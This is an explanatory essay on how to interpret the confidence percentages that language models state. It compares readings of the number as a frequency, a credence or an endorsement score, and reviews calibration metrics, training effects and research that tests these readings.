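# Is a language model's stated percentage a probability or a strength-of-endorsement score?

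## How a language model comes to state a percentage

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by calculating which fragments are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People who use them often want to know how far to trust an answer, and one way to find out is to ask the model, which usually replies with a number. A stated percentage is a number from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1) that a model writes when someone asks how likely or how certain something is. Researchers call it verbalized or verbal confidence.

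Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model correctly answers "St. Louis". The person then asks how likely that answer is to be right, and the model writes "85%". *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses almost the same procedure. Its first prompt asks for only the answer, and its second asks for only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Other researchers ask for both at once. For example, the prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct".

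### The number is text

The model produces "85%" in the same way as it produced "St. Louis". Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software either draws one at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. After the question, the answer and the request for a number, the model might give 40% to "85", 30% to "90", 20% to "95" and the remainder to everything else. The 40% chance that the model writes "85" is easy to confuse with the 85% that appears on the screen. Nothing in this process forces the written number to match any probability the model calculates, just as a model can write "it is 20 degrees outside" without access to a thermometer.

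Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a model that is given a question $x$ and writes some reasoning $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$, drawing $c$ from a distribution $\pi(c \mid x, r, a)$. This notation means only that the stated confidence depends on the text before it, including the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers of two models fixed and reworded the request without changing its meaning. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

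The stated percentage need not be arbitrary, since a good deal of calculation could go into producing it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found signs that one model computes an assessment of its answer before it writes a rating.

### Three readouts for one answer

A readout is a way of getting a number out of a model, and the stated percentage is only one of them. Another is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. "St. Louis" might consist of three tokens, "St", "." and "Louis", with probabilities 0.50, 0.98 and 0.98. (These numbers, like the others for this example, are invented.) Their product, 0.48, is the probability of the whole string. But products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, *Can Multiple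 Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes it as

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right),$$

which comes to 0.78 for "St. Louis".

The remaining readout is agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If it answers "St. Louis" six times out of ten, "Chicago" three times (the organisers first awarded the 1904 Games to Chicago) and "London" once, the most common answer has an agreement score of 60%. Meyer and colleagues instead take the model's original answer and measure the share of further samples that match it. If that original answer were "Chicago", these ten samples would give a score of 30%, rather than the 60% for "St. Louis".

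For one model and one question, we have 85% from the stated percentage, 78% or 48% from the tokens, and 60% from agreement. It would be a mistake to treat one of these as the model's real confidence and the others as bad measurements of it. The token probability applies to a particular string of characters, so if the model also gives 9% to the spelling "Saint Louis", that 9% counts towards the same city but not the same string. Agreement measures how often the model would give an answer, which is only indirectly about the Olympics. Only the stated percentage is worded as a claim about whether the answer is correct, and it is uncertain whether it actually measures that.

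The gaps in real data can be larger than the invented ones. Kim and Kang took five open models and four sets of questions, fixed each model's answers, and measured the token probability of those answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. Anyone checking a stated percentage against a token probability therefore first has to specify the context in which the token probability is measured.

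Agreement has a different weakness, which is that a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer and colleagues gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and drew three extra samples for each question. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and all three extra samples repeated the error in four of them. The same happened in two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. These counts are too small to support an error rate, but they show that all the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

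### Why the stated percentage is often the only one to be had

All three readouts are available with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Most people use closed models through a company's interface, and the companies have been withdrawing token probabilities (logprobs). OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but ignores requests for logprobs and returns the field empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the absence of logprobs was a bug. The reply was that it is intended and that the 3.X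 models no longer return them.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, would pose a problem even if the companies relented. The working has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the final tokens are close to a copy. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that the answer's token probabilities can then be artificially high, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the model's confidence in its eventual answer through each step of the working. For the open model gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, that confidence was mostly close to either its level with no reasoning or its level with all of it. In most cases, it moved from one level to the other in a single sentence. A token probability read after that sentence shows that the model has settled on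 an answer, which is already clear without it.

Agreement can still be measured on closed models, since it needs only text. It costs more because ten samples require ten runs, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model working through a task can attach a stated percentage to each action at little extra expense. Agreement also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature zero, a model will give more or less the same answer every time, so agreement will be near 100% whatever the question. OpenAI's guide instructs developers to omit this setting as well whenever reasoning is on, and Meyer and colleagues could not set it for Claude Sonnet 5. Long answers also require a judgment about which ones agree. For many users, the stated percentage is therefore the only practical readout, but that is because of access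 and price and is not evidence that the number is a good one.

### What training could put into the number

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human text, in which people use percentages for many purposes. A forecaster who writes "70% chance of rain" is referring to a frequency that could be counted, but a football fan who is "110% sure" of a signing is not. A model that learns to continue both kinds of text learns which numbers people write in which contexts, and predicting the next token does not by itself favour the forecaster's usage over the fan's.

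Xia and colleagues tried to trace stated percentages back to this material in OLMo and Llama models with public training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the number by comparing the adjustments that each text would make to the model. In OLMo2-13B, the texts about the subject had more influence in 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the texts about confidence did, a slight edge for the confidence texts. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, in favour of the subject texts. These estimates are noisy, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, and neither ratio is extreme, so both kinds of text plausibly influence the number, in proportions that vary even within one family of models.

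Later in training, developers commonly tune a model on human ratings of its replies. A rater typically compares two or more replies to the same prompt. That is too few to check whether answers marked 85% are right 85% of the time, but the rater can judge how each reply comes across. This could plausibly push the stated percentages up, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human ratings made stated overconfidence worse.

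Developers can also reward the number directly. Wang and colleagues examine a reward of the form

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty works out at $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, writing 0.6 costs 0.24 on average and writing 0.95 costs about 0.36. Here at last is a kind of training that aims the number at a probability.

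Training toward a target does not guarantee that the model reaches it, however. The model learns only from the numbers it writes during training, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for any value is proportional to how often the model writes it. Before this training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, so the signal for low values was weak. Qwen3-8B kept much of its old habit of stating high values after training on the reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

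### Some tools from probability theory

Probabilities must satisfy three axioms. No probability is negative, something certain to be true has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if "St. Louis hosted" has probability 0.6 and "Chicago hosted" has 0.3, then "St. Louis or Chicago hosted" must have 0.9. It follows that the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1, and that "an American city hosted" can never be less probable than "St. Louis hosted".

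Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Let London have the remaining 0.1. Given that the host city was American, the probability of St. Louis is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

Odds express a probability $p$ as the ratio $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. They are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A clue that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability to about 0.92. A one-point change in percentage takes more evidence near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, takes about eighteen times as much evidence as going from 50% to 51%.

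AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. If a model states 90% and 80% for two right answers and 85% and 60% for two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher number in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the two models' stated percentages had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, well above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement, though these figures are rough because there were so few errors.

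A high AUROC means the scores help in choosing which answers to check, but it is much weaker evidence of what the numbers mean. Squaring every score in the example (to 0.81 and 0.64 for the right answers, and 0.7225 and 0.36 for the wrong ones) leaves the AUROC at 0.75, although 0.9 and 0.81 cannot both be the probability that the same answer is right. A score can also have a high AUROC without depending on the model's answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that reflects only how hard each question is, and that score reached an AUROC of 0.83.

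### What the percent sign leaves open

People use percentages for scores as well as probabilities. An exam or a film can score 85%, and someone filling in a questionnaire can agree 85% with a statement without thinking it has a 15% chance of being false. Using the word "probability" in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will state one, because the model could have learned that numbers in the eighties and nineties tend to follow that word without learning what would make them correct.

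The 85% for St. Louis might be a frequency, meaning that about 85 in every 100 such answers turn out right. It might be a degree of belief, which has to fit with the model's other beliefs and change with the evidence. Or it might only indicate how strongly the model endorses its answer. If 85% is a probability that we can trust, we should be willing to bet on St. Louis, risking up to $17 for every $3 we could win. If it is only an endorsement score, it doesn't imply any betting odds.

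## Three readings of the number and what each predicts

### The number as a frequency

A frequency is one count divided by another, so reading the 85% as a frequency requires a class of cases to count. The 1904 Olympics took place once, and St. Louis either hosted them or did not, so they provide no such class. In a review of research on judgment and decision-making, Fox and Ulkumen (2011) distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty concerns a single case that is true or false, and people attribute it to missing information. Aleatory uncertainty concerns a class of possible outcomes, such as the throws of a die, and relative frequency is its natural measure. Doubt about who hosted the 1904 Games is epistemic, so anyone who reads the 85% as a frequency has to choose the class.

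A stated 85% could describe how often the model is right across all the claims to which it attaches that number. The number is then correct, or calibrated, if about 85 in every 100 of those claims are true. It could also describe agreement, which is how often the model would give the same answer if asked this question repeatedly. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, its agreement is 100% but its accuracy on that question is 0%.

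Frequencies within a single class always add up, as the shares of St. Louis, Chicago and London do in any set of samples. Calibrated percentages need not, because each percentage has its own class. Suppose a model assesses four claims, two true and two false. When asked how likely each claim is to be true, it writes 50% every time, and half of them are true. When asked how likely each claim is to be false, it writes 100% for the two false ones and 0% for the two true ones. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the model's two percentages sum to 50% for each true claim and 150% for each false one. The average sum is 100%, though no individual claim has that sum. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) makes the general point that calibration on one form of question does not establish agreement between different forms.

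### The number as a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a single proposition, so it doesn't require a class of cases. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, tried to use betting to explain what it means to believe something to degree 0.85 rather than 0.80. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games and nothing otherwise. On the betting interpretation, your credence is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a credence of 0.85 is a price of 85 cents.

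Such prices have to be consistent with one another. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that puts the probability that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the probability that it is not at 0.6. Someone who bought both tickets at those prices would pay $1.30 for a pair that is certain to pay $1, and would lose 30 cents whether or not the claim is supported. A set of bets like this is a Dutch book, and only prices that obey the probability axioms are safe from one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "probabilism" for the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey these axioms. Because the view is only about rational people, it allows for actual degrees of belief that violate the axioms.

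But a credence is probably not just a betting price. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that your credence in a proposition can differ from your credence that it would be true if you bet on it. A nervous golfer might be 80% sure of holing a putt, but much less sure of holing it with $100 at stake. Something similar could happen with a language model, because its stated percentage depends on the prompt, and offering a bet changes the prompt. It seems safer to treat betting as evidence about a credence than as its definition.

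### The number as a mark of endorsement

An endorsement score measures how strongly the model agrees with a statement, and it need not be the probability that the statement is true. Two scales fit this description.

On a two-sided agreement scale, the kind many questionnaires use, 0 means complete disagreement, 50 is neutral and 100 means complete agreement. The two halves mirror each other, so someone who rates a claim 80 should rate its denial 20.

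On a one-sided support scale, 0 means that nothing supports the statement, 100 means that the support could not be stronger, and no score represents disagreement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, on which a language model could hardly have a reasonable opinion. The support for "even" and the support for "odd" are both 0, although their probabilities must sum to 1. When evidence conflicts, the two scores can total more than 100. If one good witness says that the car was blue and another says that it was not, both statements might deserve a 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* covers several alternatives to probability theory. One of them, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, resembles a support scale in that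 the numbers for a claim and its denial can sum to less than 1.

People asked for a probability can treat the scale as something like an agreement scale without being told to. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. The answers showed a "blip" at 50. Two studies traced it to the open-ended format, in which respondents supply their own number, and the blip vanished when the response scale offered explicit options. Fischhoff and De Bruin conclude that some people who write 50% mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense that they have no idea. Many of these people presumably gave ordinary probabilities elsewhere in the same survey. A language model learns from text that such people wrote, so its 50% could be ambiguous in the same way. The same model might also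 use the number differently under different formats.

### From the role of a credence to a set of tests

The case for testing the credence reading in particular ways runs as follows.

1. A stated percentage expresses a credence only if some state of the model plays the role of a credence and the percentage reports that state.
2. A state that plays this role fits together with the model's other credences as the axioms require, changes in response to evidence, and guides choices.
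3. So if the percentages express credences, those for related claims should fit together, they should move by the right amount when evidence arrives, and the model should choose as they imply.

The first premise is hard to deny. Someone who reads "85%" aloud from a card has not expressed a credence of 0.85, even if 85% is a very good estimate.

The second premise rests on the tradition of Ramsey and de Finetti, and some parts of it are more secure than others. The usual rule for evidence is conditionalization, which says that after learning $E$, your new credence in any proposition should equal your old credence in it given $E$. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that philosophers accept constraints on beliefs held at one time much more widely than constraints linking beliefs at different times, and they leave open whether a language model has to satisfy any constraints of the second kind. A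 failure to conditionalize exactly is therefore weaker evidence that a stated percentage isn't a credence than a blatant contradiction between two percentages given at once, though it would still be a serious defect if someone wanted to use the number as a probability.

One objection is that people often break the axioms, yet nobody concludes that they have no credences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), go further and argue that we should not define degrees of belief through betting or preference. They imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs about the scene before him but no preferences. If they are right and credences are more basic than the behaviour that usually accompanies them, a model could fail every behavioural test and still have credences.

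This objection does rule out treating the tests as pass or fail. Herrmann and Levinstein say that their own requirements come in degrees, and that humans are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. But some standard has to remain, because, as Wilder, a researcher who writes about the psychology of language models, points out, we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. A description in terms of beliefs is therefore empty unless it is tied to what a rational agent would believe. The size and pattern of the departures from coherence both matter. Percentages that miss by a few points in random directions look like a noisy credence. If a model reliably gives three mutually exclusive claims 50% each, some other scale explains its answers better.

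A speaker can also have a credence and misreport it. The football fan who is "110% sure" of a signing may have an ordinary credence of 0.9 and would perhaps bet accordingly. The first premise requires both that the credence exists and that the number reports it, and a test on stated percentages alone checks both conditions at once. Choices can help separate them. Suppose a model states 50% for each of three exclusive claims but consistently buys $1 tickets on each of them at up to 33 cents and no higher. Something in the model would then be working like a credence of about a third, and the stated percentage would be a poor report of it. If the model's choices were as inconsistent as its percentages, there would be little reason to posit a credence.

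### Does a model have credences to report?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about describing models as more or less confident.

Keeling and Street claim that researchers who call a model "75% confident" generally mean it literally. Researchers apply the phrase to propositions about the world, such as who directed the film *Fight Club*, so it isn't shorthand for the probability of a next token. Keeling and Street also argue that the phrase describes the model's state of mind, and not just a useful number that engineers have extracted, because the researchers' stated goal is often honesty, which includes accurate reporting of the model's own state. Some of those researchers warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that would be pointless if calibration were all they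 wanted. These arguments are about what researchers mean and don't settle what the number is, and an engineer who cares only about calibration can decline the literal interpretation.

The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a psychologically real state that helps cause behaviour, not just a mathematical summary of someone's choices. They set aside the models' own reports of confidence, because training on human language would explain those reports whether or not the models had credences. They see more promise in an argument from abilities. A model can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of belief about the layout might explain this ability, but so might sensitivity to statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also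 train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the information comes in degrees or functions as a belief.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions are good enough that Smolin finds it useful to describe the models as holding beliefs, and predictability broadly rises with capability. This strengthens the case for a belief-like state if predicting behaviour is the accepted standard. It remains open whether the percentage a model writes matches the hidden quantity and, as Wilder notes, whether such a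 belief would belong to the model or to a particular conversation.

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the current ways of measuring them could be unreliable. The software usually draws the stated percentage at random, so it cannot be true that the model has a credence of exactly $c$ if and only if it reports $c$. This alone is a minor problem, since a bathroom scale that varies by a pound between weighings still measures weight, and Keeling and Street accept that a human report is also only close to the credence behind it. They suggest asking many times and looking at where the reports cluster, with the temperature at 1 and no other restriction on sampling, so that the user's settings do not distort the distribution. The more serious problem is that nobody has explained why the centre of the cluster should be the model's credence rather than, say,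 the number that people usually write in such a context.

Token probabilities do not solve this problem. Keeling and Street consider a series of rules for turning them into credences. The simplest equates the credence in a proposition with the probability of the token "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the proposition is true. This leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", so the next rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. But some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so the affirmative and negative totals do not sum to 1. The last rule therefore divides the affirmative total by the sum of the two totals. It still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which are reasonable answers. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, and the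 rules give no basis for choosing which wording should count.

### What would count as a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the difficulty of measurement by looking inside the model. They doubt that bets can measure how strongly a model believes something, as they can for a person, since a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Scoring rules have the same problem. They pay a forecaster according to how close a stated probability comes to the outcome, which gives the forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster wants the payment. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activations far more precisely than they can a human brain.

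Under one proposal, an internal representation must meet four requirements to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires it to be right about settled matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to obey the probability axioms, if it comes in degrees, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires it to work the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on statements about cities also works on arithmetic. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to determine its output. One way to test this is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes as it should. For example, reversing the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" should make it give worse advice about rain.

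None of these requirements is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of these probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is also too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true. Similarly, a model that wrote down an imagined expert's probabilities would pass a test of coherence, but its percentages would express the expert's credences and not the model's. Coherent percentages are therefore evidence that they work as probabilities, but weaker evidence about whose probabilities they are.

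A behavioural test doesn't require a model to want money. It measures whether the model's choices follow from its percentages, given the payoffs in the prompt. Smolin proposes ways to study how far models comply with the payoffs and decision rules they are given. If a model ignored the payoffs, its choices would not be evidence of its credences, but an experimenter could find that out.

### Three labels with equal support

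Suppose a hospital form has a smudged letter showing which ward a patient is in. It must be A, B or C, and nothing favours any one of them. Someone asks a model, in three separate questions, how likely it is that the ward is A, that it is B, and that it is C.

If the percentages are probabilities and are equal across the three wards, each ward must get 1/3. "The ward is not A" and "the ward is B or C" then both get 2/3.

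On a two-sided agreement scale, the natural mark for "the ward is A" is 0.5, because there is no more reason to agree with it than to disagree in favour of another ward. The same goes for B and C, so the three scores sum to 1.5. But "the ward is not A" also scores 0.5, so a claim and its denial sum to 1, and an experimenter who tested only negation would see no sign that the scores aren't probabilities.

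It helps to write down one scale that behaves in this way. If a label has probability $p$ and there are $n$ labels still in play, let the agreement score be

$$a = \frac{(n-1)\,p}{(n-1)\,p + (1-p)}.$$

The agreement score is 0.5 whenever $p = 1/n$, so an even split is always neutral. Suppose a closer look at the form reveals a stroke of ink that is three times as likely if the letter is A as if it is B or C. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The agreement scores become 0.75, 0.33 and 0.33, which sum to about 1.42. With only two labels, however, the formula reduces to $a = p$, so an experimenter cannot distinguish this scale from a probability by asking yes-or-no questions with no further alternatives, however many they ask.

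A one-sided support scale does not fix the total. If the smudge supports none of the letters, all three scores could be 0. If it somewhat resembles all three, each score could be 0.4.

The prediction of 1.5 applies only to people who use 50 to mean that they have no view, as some of the survey respondents did. Someone who scores A below 0.5 because it is more likely to be false than true is already using the scale as a probability, at least for this question, and would mark A at around a third. A total above 1 is also not conclusive by itself, because support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, predicts such totals when people judge three or more alternatives.

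Li and colleagues ask models ten questions about each item. For each of three labels, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question asks which label applies. One model they test is Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer says that answers to separate questions need not satisfy the identities of probability theory, because a choice question is relative to its options and a yes-or-no question is absolute. That might be a fair defence if the yes-or-no questions did not mention the alternatives, so Li and colleagues define all three labels in every question and state that exactly one applies. The required sums then follow from the wording.

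### Which results can separate the readings

The main principle for sorting the evidence is that a test cannot distinguish a probability from an endorsement score if its result stays the same under every order-preserving rescaling. For example, squaring probabilities preserves their order, so the squares still work as endorsement scores, but they are no longer probabilities. A test that gives the same result before and after squaring therefore cannot show that the original numbers were probabilities.

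AUROC and rank correlations depend only on how the numbers are ordered. The same is true of checking that the number rises when supporting evidence arrives, if the experimenter records only the direction, and of checking that "an American city hosted" never gets a lower number than "St. Louis hosted". Some bets also test only the order. Herrmann and Levinstein describe offering a person either a dollar if one proposition is true or a dollar if another is. The choice shows which proposition the person considers more likely, but not by how much, and squaring both credences would not change it. To measure the credences themselves, an experimenter has to vary the price or the odds and find the point at which the choice flips.

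The principle works in one direction only. A test can be sensitive to some rescalings and still fail to separate the readings that matter. Negation is the main example. Squaring 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68, so the test would catch that rescaling. But it passes the agreement scale, and it also passes any rescaling that treats a claim and its denial symmetrically, such as

$$g(p) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

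This exaggeration pushes every probability away from 0.5. It turns 0.8 and 0.2 into roughly 0.94 and 0.06, which still sum to 1. The error shows up with the three wards, where each 1/3 becomes 0.2 and the total is 0.6. A total above 1 suggests a neutral point at 50, while a total below 1 could come from exaggerated probabilities.

Numbers that don't add up like probabilities can still express credences in unfamiliar units. The philosopher Lyle Zynda described a scale of belief from 1 to 10, where each value is nine times the probability plus one. Each ward would get a 4. To combine exclusive claims on this scale, you add their numbers and subtract 1, so "A or B" gets a 7 and "A, B or C" gets the maximum of 10. Converting between this scale and probabilities seems to lose nothing, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott builds on this example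 to ask when two such representations mean the same thing. Having the same order is not enough, and in a set of slides on the subject Elliott explicitly rejects the idea that two credence functions represent the same credences whenever an order-preserving transformation relates them.

If a model always squared its probabilities before stating them, an overseer could recover them by taking square roots. No single conversion works for agreement scores, because a score of 50 corresponds to a probability of 1/3 when three wards are in play and 1/2 when there are two. Probabilities and agreement scores should therefore respond differently to evidence. Suppose the model learns that ward C was closed that day. Conditionalization requires its credence in A to rise from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2, but the agreement score stays at 50 because nothing favours A over B.

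Bets at changing odds also distinguish a credence from an agreement score. Suppose the answer is one of three wards, and a ticket on a ward pays $1 if that ward is correct. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in ward A would buy a ticket on A at any price under 33 cents and refuse it above that. An agreement score of 0.5 doesn't imply a price. Someone who treated scores of 0.5 for all three wards as prices would pay $1.50 for the three tickets and collect $1.

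The table gives each reading's predictions for the ward example. The evidence is the closure of ward C, and the bet is the $1 ticket on A with all three wards open.

| Reading | A claim and its denial | Three exclusive labels | New evidence | Bets at changing odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the world | Sum to 1 on average over many cases, but not necessarily in each case | Sum to 1 on average over many cases, but not necessarily in each case | After the news, A and B average 1/2 over many such cases | No prediction about the model's choices; someone buying at the stated prices breaks even on average |
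| Frequency among the model's own answers | Sum to 1 if both shares come from the same set of answers | Sum to 1 if all three shares come from the same set of answers | The number moves as far as the mix of answers moves | No prediction |
| Credence | 1/3 and 2/3, summing to 1 | 1/3 each, summing to 1 | A and B rise from 1/3 to 1/2 | The model buys below 33 cents and refuses above |
| Two-sided agreement scale | 1/2 and 1/2, summing to 1 | 1/2 each, summing to 1.5 | A and B stay at 1/2 | No price follows from the score |
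| One-sided support scale | Any total from 0 to 2 | Equal scores with any total from 0 to 3 | A and B may stay or rise, by no fixed amount | No price follows from the score |

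## Does the percentage match a frequency?

Most research on stated percentages tests them as frequencies, because that requires only a set of the model's answers and an answer key. If the percentages are calibrated, they can be read as frequencies, though they may also measure something else.

### Measuring calibration

In symbols, calibration means that, for every value $p$ that a model states,

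$$P(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{the model states } p) = p.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by stated percentage, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar c_b - \bar z_b\right|.$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, with an average stated confidence of $\bar c_b$ and a share $\bar z_b$ that are right. The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the stated confidence $c_i$ in each answer with the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

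$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. The table shows two invented models that each answer 20 questions and get 14 right.

| Model | Stated | Answers | Right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10 | 8 | 10 points | 1.70 |
| X | 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Y | 70% | 20 | 14 | 0 | 4.20 |

Model Y has a lower ECE than Model X (0 versus 0.05), but X has a slightly lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.205 versus 0.210). The Brier score adds a penalty for miscalibration (0.005 for X, 0 for Y) to a penalty for the uncertainty that remains among answers given the same percentage (0.200 for X, 0.210 for Y). X's second penalty is smaller because its percentages partly separate its better answers from its worse ones. Y's ECE of 0 requires only that its stated percentage match its average accuracy. In a simulation by Xia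 and colleagues, an estimator that always gave 50% had an ECE of 0.00, but its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

### The early studies

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and measured the probability the model assigned to the token "True". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin et al., 2022) trained a model to write out its uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) describes both studies as showing that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Only Lin et al.'s result bears directly on stated percentages, because Kadavath et al. measured a token probability rather than a percentage the model wrote.

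Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models tuned on human ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports their finding that these models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but was still too high when the request was simple. Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence. They found that models were often overconfident and that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

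### How current models do

Later evidence only partly supports the link with capability. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being newer than several models that beat it.

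Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models tended to state 25% on these questions. With four options and no information, 25% is the right credence, whereas the natural mark on a two-sided agreement scale would be 50%. But the instructions apparently gave 25 as the value for a random guess, so these answers are not good evidence that the percentage is a credence.

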